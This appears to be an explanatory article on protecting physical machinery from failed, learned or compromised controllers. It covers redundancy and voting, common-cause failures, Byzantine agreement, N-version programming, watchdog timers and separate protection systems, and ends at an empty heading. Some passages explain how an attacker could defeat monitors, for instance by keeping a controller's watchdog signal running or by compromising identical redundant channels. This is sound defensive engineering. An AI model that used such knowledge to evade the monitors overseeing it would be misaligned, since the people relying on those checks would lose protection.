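# Engineering defences for AI-controlled machinery: redundancy, independent safety monitors and what happens when the controller is compromised

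## Controllers, hazards and safe states

Computers control many machines that can hurt people, including cars, aircraft, factory robots and chemical plants. For decades engineers wrote the control rules by hand, and other engineers could read and check them. A growing number of controllers now use machine learning instead. A training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the controller's outputs fit a body of example data. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and it is hard to work out from the numbers. Learned controllers do better than hand-written ones at some jobs, such as picking out a pedestrian in a camera image, but most of the usual ways of showing that a machine is safe do not work on them. Engineers therefore surround the learned part with simpler equipment that limits the harm it can do. The protection this gives depends on what has gone wrong with the controller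 and on how much the equipment and the controller have in common.

### The control loop

Machines of this kind work in a loop. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards institute on protecting computers that run physical equipment, describes its parts. A sensor measures a physical property. A controller uses the measurement and a target to compute a command. An actuator, such as a valve, switch or motor, carries out the command, which changes the physical process. The sensor then measures the result, and the loop repeats.

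In a car driving straight towards a wall, radar measures the distance to the wall and wheel sensors measure speed. The primary controller, which is the system that normally commands the machine, turns those measurements into a command to brake or accelerate, perhaps ten times a second. In this example, it uses machine learning. The brakes and motor are the actuators, and the car's motion is the physical process.

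A car is in danger once an obstacle ahead is closer than the distance its brakes need to stop it. A car that slows at a constant rate a from a speed v needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. With good brakes (8 metres per second, every second), it needs 25 metres at 72 km/h and 56 metres at 108 km/h. A braking command that arrives a tenth of a second late adds 2 metres at the lower speed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on checking and overriding a controller while the machine runs, gives the extreme example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no command can stop in time.

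In engineering, a hazard is a condition that, in bad enough surroundings, leads to an unacceptable loss, such as a death or a wrecked plant. For the car, the hazard is going too fast to stop in the distance left, which happens well before the collision. Any defence has to act while the remaining distance is still longer than the stopping distance.

### Safe states

A safe state is a condition in which the machine can remain without causing harm. For a car, this means standing still somewhere out of the way, because a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is still a hazard. Once the car has stopped there and the parking brake is on, no computer has to do anything to keep it safe.

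Other machines cannot make themselves safe by stopping. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, ground vehicles and aircraft that take off vertically can usually come to rest, but an ordinary fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its nearest equivalent is circling repeatedly in clear air. A spacecraft near another spacecraft can use an orbit that never brings the two close together. These states are less secure than being parked. A small disturbance can push a spacecraft off its safe orbit, so its path needs continual correction, and an aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs out.

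The difference affects what engineers can do about a bad controller. If a factory press misbehaves, cutting the power may be enough. Cutting off an airliner's flight controls creates a new emergency, so the aircraft needs a second controller good enough to fly it. The difference also affects how safety relates to reliability. A machine is reliable if it keeps doing its job and safe if it does no harm. A car that stops whenever its radar flickers is unreliable but, on an empty road, safe. For an aircraft in flight, reliability and safety are nearly the same, because the aircraft will fall if it stops doing its job.

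### Three ways a controller goes wrong

Random hardware failure is the oldest problem and the best understood. Parts wear out, break or are disrupted by their surroundings. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, mentions electromagnetic fields and alpha particles among the causes. Engineers can estimate a part's failure rate by running many copies and counting the failures. They can then fit spare computers and take a vote among them.

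A design error works differently, because software does not wear out. The fault is there from the first day and stays until somebody removes it. It causes a failure only when a particular input reaches it. Because the outside world supplies inputs in an unpredictable order, the failures look random, even though the program responds to that input the same way every time. A spare computer running the same program repeats the mistake. Some of these faults surprise the people who wrote the program. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes a developer who assured assessors that a piece of software did not depend on GPS signals in any way. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

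A learned controller adds another kind of design error, a wrong answer to an unfamiliar input. If the car's training images showed mostly bare concrete walls, the controller might mistake a mirrored wall for open road. Reading the code will not reveal the problem, because no line is wrong in the ordinary sense, and a high average score on test images does not rule it out. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a strong benchmark result for one model does not establish that the whole machine behaves correctly, or fails safely, once conditions drift from the training data. One reason they give is that information passes through several stages between the sensor and the brakes, and uncertainty about what the camera showed can be lost at any of them.

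The third kind is compromise, in which someone or something other than the legitimate operator controls what a component does. The possible results NIST lists include altered commands and alarm thresholds, false information on operators' screens to disguise the changes, and interference with safety systems.

A broken controller and a compromised one may send the car the same bad command, but an attacker can choose the failure and when it happens. If the car spends 1% of its driving time so close to an obstacle that one wrong command would cause a crash, a random fault that produces a single wrong command has about a 1 in 100 chance of coming at such a moment. An attacker can wait for that moment. Engineers can often neglect the possibility of two unrelated parts breaking in the same minute because it almost never happens by chance, but an attacker who can reach both parts can make them fail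 together repeatedly.

In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham compared designing the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify each other to programming a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasted this machine with "Murphy's computer", which suffers only random errors and mistakes. Most safety engineering calculations are about Murphy's computer. A failure rate per hour is meaningful for a worn bearing but means very little for a compromise, because the likelihood of a compromise depends on who wants to cause harm and what they can reach.

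### What testing can show

The standard for the most serious failures in commercial aviation is a probability of one in a billion, which Hobbs and colleagues express per flight hour. Even without an attacker, it is not practical to show by testing alone that a controller fails less often than once in a billion hours.

If failures arrive at a steady rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that a controller's failure rate is below a limit, an engineer needs a failure-free test long enough that a controller exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives T = 3.0/λ. For a limit of one failure per billion hours, T is about 3 billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years. Ladkin gives the general rule that supporting a rate below 10^−x per hour takes 3 × 10^x failure-free hours for 95% confidence and 4.6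 × 10^x for 99%.

Butler and Finelli set out the general argument and considered possible ways around it. In their example, a system is allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A tester with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and they note that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely use more than ten.

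Cars are cheaper than flight computers, and a fleet of a million, each driven an hour a day, would collect 3 billion hours of evidence in a little over eight years. But that evidence would come only after the cars were on the road, with the public as test subjects, and any software update in the meantime would change the system being tested.

Fixing faults as they appear does not make the method practical either. Butler and Finelli took records of six programs as testers removed bugs one by one, and fitted a curve to the improvement. If the improvement continued along the curve, finding just the last bug that had to be removed to meet the aviation target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

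Simulation looks more promising, because a computer can run tests faster than real time. How much this helps depends on how often the controller takes in new data. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a month could be tested to their target in 16 days, if each input took a tenth of a second to test. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so the testing would again take 1.14 million years, and the car in front of the wall has the same problem. Computers have become much faster and cheaper since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very extensive simulated testing is now feasible, but they observe that the doubt then shifts to the equipment that runs the tests and the program that judges whether each result was right. For example, a simulator that never includes a mirrored wall cannot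 show how the car would respond to one, even over a billion simulated hours.

That last problem is general, because the statistics hold only if inputs come up as often, and in the same mixture, in the test as in later use. Ladkin insists on taking this condition literally. He describes software with a maintenance mode, switched on by a specific combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its critical job. A long and flawless operating record may not include that combination, so it can't show how the software will perform in a new setting where the combination sometimes occurs. Ladkin adds that a malicious insider who knew of the mode could cause an almost continual loss of the function. No amount of ordinary operating history would have warned of this. Matching test inputs to later use is especially hard for a learned controller, whose worst errors come on inputs unlike its training data.

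### Failure on demand

The car's primary controller works all the time, while an automatic emergency brake does nothing for months and then has to act once, quickly. A failure rate per hour is an awkward measure for equipment that acts so rarely, so engineers use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a protective function does not act when it is needed. A brake with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would, on average, fail to act in one of every 10,000 emergencies.

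Testing can support modest figures of this kind. By Ladkin's rule, an engineer needs about 30,000 demands without a failure to support a figure of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. Many protective functions suit this kind of statistical testing because they return to the same starting condition after each use, so one test does not affect the next. More ambitious figures are again beyond what testing can show. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the protection system of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B had to achieve 1 in 10 million, and a reactor proposed for Britain two decades later had to achieve 1 in a billion. They hold that what an engineer can show depends on the system, since a few lines of code with no operating system underneath are a very different case from air traffic control, and they reject the fixed limit on justifiable claims, often 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000,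 that other writers have attributed to them.

### Limiting what the controller can cause

Multiplying the two measures gives the overall crash rate. Suppose tests show that the car's primary controller puts it on course for a collision no more than once in 10,000 hours, and that a separate emergency brake fails on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. The car would then hit the wall about once in 100 million hours. Showing that rate directly would take 300 million hours of failure-free driving, while testing the two parts separately takes 30,000 hours and 30,000 demands.

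The multiplication is valid only if the brake is no more likely than usual to fail when the controller has failed. If both use the same radar, and one in ten of the controller's dangerous errors happens because the radar misses the wall, the brake will miss the wall in those cases too. The car will then crash about once in 100,000 hours, a thousand times more often than calculated, even though each part may have passed every test when tested separately.

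When nobody can prove a controller safe, designers can leave it unproved and limit the harm it can cause. Zheng and colleagues want to keep the learned model outside the part of the machine that people have to trust. A safety monitor checks the machine's state or the learned controller's commands, and a simpler backup controller, tested or proved safe, takes over when the monitor finds a problem. The standard form of this design is the Simplex architecture. Hobbs and colleagues explain that it saves work because the people who verify the safety mechanism need not consider how the primary controller pursues its goals. Their job gets no harder as that controller grows more complex, and they need not start again each time somebody retrains it.

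The same tutorial warns that the extra equipment costs money, adds parts that can fail and gives an attacker more to target. It recommends using a simple controller alone where one can do the whole job. A safety mechanism also doesn't make up for a poor primary controller. If the car's controller needs the brake to intervene every hour instead of every 10,000 hours, the car will hit the wall about once every 10,000 hours, even with the same good brake.

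## Redundant controllers and voting

Engineers usually build a dependable machine from undependable parts by fitting more of them than the job needs. The car in the earlier calculation had one emergency brake, which sometimes failed when needed. Its designers could add a second, with its own radar and computer. Engineers call each complete chain from sensor to decision a channel. With more than one channel, the designers also need a rule for handling disagreements between them.

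### Missed trips and false trips

A protective function trips when it acts, for example by braking a car or shutting down a reactor. It can fail by not acting when it should (a missed trip) or by acting when nothing is wrong (a false trip).

In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either channel can trip the machine alone. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) describes the usual wiring, with two switches in series, so that opening either one cuts the current and shuts the equipment down. A trip is therefore missed only if both channels fail. If each channel fails independently on 1 demand in 100, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01).

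The drawback is that either channel can also trip the machine falsely. If each brake channel detects an obstacle that isn't there once in ten years, the car brakes needlessly about once every five years. In a chemical plant a false trip mostly means lost production, but a car that stops suddenly on a motorway may be hit from behind. The designers could require both channels to agree before the car brakes, which almost eliminates false trips. But then one failed channel prevents braking, and the chance of a missed trip rises to about 0.02, which is worse than with a single channel.

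Two-out-of-three voting, in which the machine trips when any two of three channels call for it, is the common compromise between avoiding missed trips and avoiding false ones. A missed trip needs at least two failures, and there are three possible pairs, so if each channel has a 0.01 chance of failing, the probability is about 3 × 0.01² = 0.0003. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* explains that a channel stuck on "trip" leaves a one-out-of-two system, since either of the others can complete the pair. If a channel can no longer call for a trip, both of the others must agree. The machine stays protected and keeps running after either failure. Two-out-of-three does fairly well on both kinds of error, but the trade magazine PTQ (2024) points out that it is no better than one-out-of-two at avoiding missed trips, and no better than two-out-of-two at avoiding false ones.

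### Shared causes

All of those figures assume that failures are independent. A common-cause failure is the failure of several components from one shared cause. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, splits the shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several items failed together. In one of his examples, a room full of gas detectors becomes humid. The humidity is the root cause, and the shared room is the coupling factor. The detectors may fail weeks apart, but if nobody tests them in the meantime, none of them will work when the gas leaks. In another example, solids plug the small pipe that connects two pressure sensors to the process. Rausand says that looking for coupling factors amounts to looking for similarities in design, software, location, procedures or maintenance staff.

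The beta-factor model is the simplest way to include common-cause failures in the calculation. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable all the channels at once, and that the rest are independent. If each channel has a failure probability of 0.01 and β is 10%, the shared part is 0.001 and each channel's independent part is 0.009. A one-out-of-two system then fails on 0.009² + 0.001 of demands, or about 0.0011. That is about eleven times the 0.0001 expected if all failures were independent, and nearly all of it comes from the shared part.

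| Arrangement | Missed trips per demand, independent | Missed trips per demand, 10% shared | False trips, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in 10 years |
| One-out-of-two | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 1 in 5 years |
| Two-out-of-two | 0.02 | 0.019 | 1 in 18,000 years |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 1 in 6,000 years |

The last column assumes that a channel's false alarm lasts for a day, until somebody repairs the channel. If 10% of the false alarms were shared too, the figures of thousands of years would fall to about a hundred years.

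Shared failures limit how far extra channels can reduce missed trips. Adding a third channel to the one-out-of-two brake, with any of the three able to trip it, would reduce the probability of a missed trip from 0.0011 to 0.0010, and a hundred more channels would barely lower it further. Reducing β, the fraction of failures that are shared, from 10% to 5% would nearly halve it.

The model is crude because a shared cause sometimes disables only some of the channels. *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) doubles the shared term for two-out-of-three voting, where losing any two channels is enough to cause a failure. The formula gives about 0.0024 for the example in the table, compared with 0.0011 for one-out-of-two.

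The value of β has often been a matter of judgement. To base it on field data, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations and sorted the failures into independent and shared. They suggested values of 12% for shutdown valves, 15% for gas detectors and for instruments such as pressure transmitters, and 20% for fire dampers. The industry's handbook had given 5% to 7%. For a pair of transmitters that each fail on 1 demand in 100, raising β from the handbook's 6% to 15% increases the chance of a missed trip from about 0.0007 to 0.0016. For a given type of equipment, some installations had no shared failures at all, while others had very many. β therefore depends on how a site installs and maintains its equipment as well as on the equipment itself, and a value copied from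 a handbook may be far from the right one for a particular site.

### Conflicting messages

Voting also requires a shared input, because working computers will agree only if they start from the same data. Suppose three computers each work out a braking command from one radar, and the radar's output stage is failing. One computer may receive a distance of 40 metres and another 10, so both calculate correctly but reach opposite conclusions. Lamport, Shostak and Pease observe in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that running a single wire to all the computers does not solve the problem, because some may read a marginal voltage as a 0 and others as a 1.

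Three computers cannot guarantee agreement by comparing the messages they received if one of them may be faulty in any way at all. Call the sender A and the receivers B and C. B receives "brake" from A, but C tells B that A's message was "don't brake". Either C is faulty and altered the message, or A is faulty and sent two different ones, and B has the same evidence in both cases. If C is faulty, B must follow A, because receivers must obey a working sender. Since B cannot tell the cases apart, it must always follow what A sent it, and by the same reasoning so must C. If A is faulty, it can then make B brake and C accelerate.

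Adding a fourth participant, D, solves the problem. A sends its value to B, C and D. Each of them passes on what it received to the other two, then takes the majority of the three values it holds. If D is faulty, B and C each hold two correct copies and one that may be wrong, so the majority is correct. If A is faulty, B, C and D all relay correctly, so they hold the same three values and reach the same result, whatever A sent.

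In general, tolerating f faulty participants takes at least 3f + 1 in total. The proof reduces larger numbers to the case of three. If 3f participants could tolerate f faults, three computers could each simulate a third of them and so tolerate one fault, which is impossible. The number of messages rises steeply with the number of faults. The method just described needs 9 messages among four participants to tolerate one fault, and its extension to two faults needs 156 messages among seven.

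Three participants are enough to tolerate one fault if they sign their messages with signatures nobody else can forge. C can no longer invent an order from A, and if A signs two contradictory orders, B and C can compare them and fall back on an agreed default. Lamport and colleagues note that a very simple signature is enough against random malfunctions, since a broken circuit is unlikely to produce a valid one by chance. Against what they call a "malicious intelligence", designing the signature becomes a problem in cryptography.

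Agreement of this kind guarantees only that the working computers all use the same value. If the radar wrongly reports an open road to all of them, they will agree that the road is open. The paper therefore recommends redundant sensors as well as redundant computers. It also mentions the cheaper approach of assuming that a faulty computer may stop responding but will never respond wrongly. It rejects that assumption where extremely high reliability is required, but a designer can take steps to make it true.

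### Dissimilar flight computers

Airbus uses redundant computers on its fly-by-wire aircraft, where computers and electrical signals link the pilot's controls to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, states that the system must not send out erroneous signals and must remain available. Each flight control computer contains a command unit, which calculates the order to the control surface, and a monitor unit, which calculates it separately. A comparator checks the two results against each other. If they differ by too much for too long, the computer disconnects itself, so that it sends no order instead of a wrong one, and another computer takes over. According to *The Airbus Flight Control System Architecture*, a short set of teaching notes, the aircraft has five of these computers, and any one of them can run the control software.

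Two identical computers would share any design error and produce the same wrong output, so Airbus uses different designs for the aircraft's primary and secondary computers. According to Sommerville's (2004) lecture slides on the system, the two types use different processors, their chips come from different manufacturers, and different companies design and supply them. The teaching notes add that different teams write the software for each channel in different programming languages. The secondary computers also run simpler software, which provides only the critical functions.

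Different hardware should deal with most faults in a chip. Whether different teams make different mistakes is less clear.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

N-version programming means writing several programs to one specification and voting on their outputs. Its advocates hoped that independent teams would make independent errors, so that voting would protect against software faults as it does against worn-out parts. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, listed systems that already relied on the idea. The Airbus A310 ran two separate programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and disconnected the system if they disagreed. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signalling around Gothenburg, and turned the signals red if they disagreed. Some advocates argued that voting would make careful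 testing less necessary, and one had suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists.

The experiment used 27 programs, nine written by students at the University of Virginia and eighteen by students at the University of California, Irvine. The students all worked from the same specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor, and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Each had a different set of tests, so that a common set would not filter out faults that several programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. They estimated that a million unusual radar events might correspond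 to twenty years of real use.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with the roughly 127 predicted from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. The excess was far too large to be chance, and independence was rejected at the 99% confidence level.

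The faults were ordinary mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles when they should have compared the angles. This is harmless in pure mathematics but causes errors with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of the faults found occurred in two or more programs, and programs from both universities shared faults. The program written by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with the others.

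Proponents of the method objected to the result. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of its pioneers, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had measured a casual classroom process, with too little testing and too few rules for keeping the teams apart. They said a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own later experiment, they removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

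In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because two quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and a vote is lost either way. They wrote that the UCLA work had not tested for independence at all. They also pointed to an experiment led by NASA, which used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to the one the critics favoured. Its results also contradicted independence, and one of the critics had taken part in it. That seems the strongest reply, since it answers the complaint about method with data. Still, both experiments used small programs written at universities, and Knight and Leveson had cautioned that their result might not extend to other applications.

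Voting among programs still improved reliability in the experiment. The reply gives an average failure rate of 0.00004 for groups of three programs, about a seventeenth of the rate for one. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been roughly 0.000001, so an engineer who calculated the gain by multiplying the individual failure rates would have overstated it by a factor of more than thirty.

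### Why separate efforts fail together

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee published an explanation of why separately written programs fail together. As *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) summarises it, some inputs are hard for everyone, so programs fail on the same inputs even when people write them separately.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. The chance that one program fails on a random input is the average of θ. Programs written by two teams working separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so the chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average of θ plus the variance of θ. Unless every input is equally hard, the variance is above zero, and the chance that both programs fail is greater than the product of their individual chances of failing.

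Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Multiplying the two failure rates would give joint failures on 1 input in a million, but the true figure is 1% × 10% × 10%, or 1 in 10,000. Even if the programs were written independently, when one fails, the other has a 10% chance of failing too.

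Littlewood and Miller later extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods. If what is hard under one method is easy under another, joint failures can become rarer, in principle even rarer than if the teams' versions failed independently. This is the best argument for making teams work differently as well as separately, as Airbus does by using different programming languages.

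None of this gives a failure rate for a particular aircraft's redundant controllers. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical systems need. Showing that two programs almost never fail together takes as many hours of failure-free testing as showing that one program almost never fails.

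N-version programming used to be confined to a few industries because writing everything several times was expensive. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), on the blog Shape of Code, reports that people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply. The variance term applies to these programs too, and versions from one model might well have more hard inputs in common than the 27 students' programs did.

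### Shared errors in learned models

A designer might run several learned models side by side and let them vote on what the camera shows. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured how much the errors of such models overlap. They drove a car around a town in a simulator, recorded 2,000 images from its central camera, and gave the same images to five object detectors of different designs.

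The first detector made at least one mistake in 31.1% of the images, and all five did in 22.9%. The figures for the first two detectors imply that the second erred in 39.5% of the images and that both erred in 29.0%. If their errors were independent, both would have erred in about 12%. The second detector made a mistake in 93% of the images where the first did.

Counting errors by image exaggerates how often detectors fail together, because one may miss a cyclist and another a van in the same image. Nagao and Machida therefore also counted errors by object. By that count, the share of detections that every running model got wrong fell from 19.4% with one model to 9.6% with two and 4.4% with five. Combining similar designs helped least. Two detectors from the YOLO family were both wrong on 15.6% of detections, while the best pair of different designs were both wrong on 7.1%.

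These figures show what a perfect voting rule could achieve by always picking a model that was right, and real rules do worse. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, the best single detector reached 0.588. Four detectors reached 0.609 with a rule that accepted any object reported by at least half of them, but adding a fifth, weaker detector lowered the score to 0.559. The study covers one simulated town and a handful of detectors, so the exact numbers will not carry over to other cars. But the theory of hard inputs predicts this kind of overlap, and the overlap is far too large to justify multiplying the models' error rates together.

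All five detectors received the same image. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) makes the general point that differences between voting AI models do not help when every model receives the same faulty evidence. Using different kinds of sensor should help more, since bright sun that blinds a camera does not affect radar. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists faults that get past this redundancy too. Software can freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines it. A calibration error can shift where the car places an object while each sensor, checked alone, still appears to work.

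Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, conclude that a system running several copies or versions of a computation is still vulnerable to the correlated faults common in learned components. They prefer the Simplex approach of pairing the learned component with a safety monitor simple enough to verify.

### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Redundant equipment protects only the functions that use it. The Boeing 737 MAX had two flight control computers and two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing added a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle rose too high. MCAS used only one of the two sensors on any one flight.

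In October 2018, a miscalibrated sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down as the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines flight began giving false readings just after take-off. MCAS again acted on them, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

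In voting terms, MCAS was a single channel, and its false trips killed people. The sensor on the other side of the aircraft was available on both flights. Comparing the two sensors could not have shown which was right, since two that disagree have no majority, but the aircraft could fly without MCAS, so the safe response to a disagreement was to leave it off. Boeing's redesigned software compares both sensors and keeps MCAS off if they differ by more than a few degrees. Choosing a safe response would be harder for a function that the aircraft cannot do without, so a third sensor is worth adding there.

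### Redundancy against an attacker

Voting limits what an attacker can do with a single channel. In a one-out-of-two system, an attacker who controls one channel can shut the machine down at will but cannot stop the other channel from tripping it. If both channels must agree, an attacker who controls one can block every trip. In a two-out-of-three system, an attacker who controls one channel can neither force nor block a trip, as long as the other two work.

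If the channels are identical, an attacker who has compromised one may need almost no extra effort to compromise the second, because every copy of the software has the same weaknesses and the same method works on each. For this kind of event β is close to 100%, and the 0.0012 in the table does not account for it. In 2017, the attackers behind the TRITON malware got into an industrial safety controller despite its triple redundancy.

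With diverse channels, an attacker has to find a separate weakness in each, which may take much longer. As with compromise in general, nobody can state this gain as a failure rate. Hauge and colleagues could estimate β for valves from maintenance records, but no comparable records exist for estimating how often someone who has broken into one type of flight computer will also break into another. That depends heavily on whether the two types share a supplier or code. An attacker who can spoof a sensor that both rely on may not need to break into either.

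The rule of 3f + 1 has the same gap. It holds however the faulty participants behave, even if an attacker controls them, which makes it stronger than any calculation based on failure rates. But the designer has to assume f, the maximum number of faulty participants. A designer who installs seven computers to tolerate two compromised ones still has to explain why an attacker who compromised two could not compromise a third.

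## Watchdog timers and separate protection systems

A watchdog timer or separate protection system can guard a machine with only one controller, whereas voting needs several to compare. The watchdog timer checks that the controller's program is still running on schedule. The protection system measures the machine itself and acts when a reading passes a limit, whatever the controller is doing.

### The watchdog timer

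A watchdog timer resets or stops a computer that fails to signal on schedule. It is usually a small circuit that counts down from a fixed value. Suppose the car's primary controller repeats its calculation every 100 milliseconds. At the end of each cycle, the program signals the watchdog, which resets the count to 120 milliseconds. The count never reaches zero while the program runs normally. If the program freezes, the count runs out, and the watchdog either restarts the processor or cuts the power to the actuators.

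A simple watchdog like this catches only late signals. A program stuck in a short loop that contains the signalling instruction would send thousands of signals a second, and the count would never run out. Many watchdogs therefore accept a signal only within a time window. If the window is 80 to 120 milliseconds, a signal after 5 milliseconds has the same effect as no signal.

How much a watchdog catches also depends on which part of the program sends the signal. A separate background routine may keep sending it after the main program has hung. It is safer to send the signal once per cycle, after checking that every task has finished. The watchdog needs its own clock too, because if it counts the pulses of the processor's clock and that clock stops, the countdown stops as well.

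Restarting clears many temporary faults, but it takes time. If the car's computer needs two seconds to restart, a car at 108 km/h travels more than 60 metres before the computer is running again, and it needs only 56 metres to stop. Braking immediately would usually be safer. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its watchdog has to disconnect the frozen computer and let another one fly.

A basic watchdog checks only timing. The neural networks that interpret camera images mostly do the same number of calculations whatever the picture shows, so a network can mistake a mirrored wall for open road and still deliver its answer on time. Some watchdogs also send the program a small sum and check the result. A correct result shows that the processor can still calculate, but not that "accelerate" was the right command. An attacker who has replaced the program can keep the part that signals the watchdog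 and so avoid triggering it.

### Sensor, logic solver and valve

Detecting a dangerous command that arrives on time requires measuring what the machine is doing. A protection system, which industry calls a safety instrumented system, uses separate sensors, logic and actuators to bring a process to a safe state when it passes a limit. For example, if a primary controller holds the gas in a chemical vessel at 8 bar by adjusting a feed valve, and the vessel ruptures at 16 bar, the protection system's limit would be set between those two pressures.

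The separate protection system on this vessel has three parts. A second pressure sensor, which the primary controller does not use, measures the pressure. A logic solver, which may be a small computer or just a set of relays, compares the reading with a trip point of 10 bar. A second valve on the feed pipe can shut off the gas. Compressed air holds this valve open against a spring. When the vessel pressure passes 10 bar, the logic solver releases the air and the spring closes the valve. A cut cable or a lost air supply also closes it, so many equipment faults cause a false trip rather than a missed one.

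The valve closes at 10 bar whether the controller has a broken part or a programming error, receives an unfamiliar input, or is under an attacker's control. The protection system's designers therefore do not need to understand the controller.

They do need to know how fast things can go wrong. If the pressure rises by 0.5 bar a second, it takes 12 seconds to get from the trip point to rupture. Sensing, logic and valve movement all have to fit into that time. If the sensor takes 1 second to register the change, the logic solver half a second and the valve 6 seconds, the valve is shut after 7.5 seconds, with the pressure at 13.75 bar. This valve is too slow by a common rule of thumb, which allows the equipment only half the available time (6 seconds here) because valves get slower with age and the pressure may go on rising for a while after the feed stops.

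If the pressure rose by 1 bar a second, the vessel would burst after 6 seconds with the valve still closing, even though no part of the protection system had failed. The design therefore assumes a limit on how fast the controller can raise the pressure. If an engineer took the figure of 0.5 bar a second from years of records under a hand-written controller, it may be too low for a learned one, which could open the feed valve further or faster. An attacker could do so deliberately. One remedy is to fit a plate with a small hole in the feed pipe, which limits the flow whatever command the valve receives. Lowering the trip point to 9 bar would gain 2 seconds but cause more false trips, since the normal pressure is 8 bar.

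### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety equipment, grades protective functions into four safety integrity levels. For low-demand functions, those needed no more than once a year, each level corresponds to a range for the average probability that the function fails when needed.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous events reduced by a factor of |
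|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

If the controller lets the pressure run away once in ten years, and the protection system fails on 1 demand in 100, the vessel bursts about once in a thousand years (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year). A company with 200 such vessels should expect a rupture about every five years. If it can accept only one rupture per vessel every 10,000 years, it needs a protection system that fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000.

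Much of the failure probability comes from undetected faults. A shutoff valve may stand open for years and rust in place, unnoticed until somebody tries to close it. Suppose the valve sticks once in 50 years on average. If a technician tests it every year, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for an average of half a year, so the valve is unable to close 1% of the time. With a test every five years, that rises to 5%. A plant that postpones its tests this long therefore makes the valve five times as likely to fail when needed, even though the equipment is the same.

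This calculation doesn't cover design errors, because testing more often doesn't remove a mistake in the logic solver's program. To limit such errors, IEC 61508 prescribes development methods that become stricter at higher safety integrity levels. Nobody has measured how much each method lowers the probability of failure, so for software the level mostly indicates how carefully people wrote and checked it.

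### What the standards require about independence

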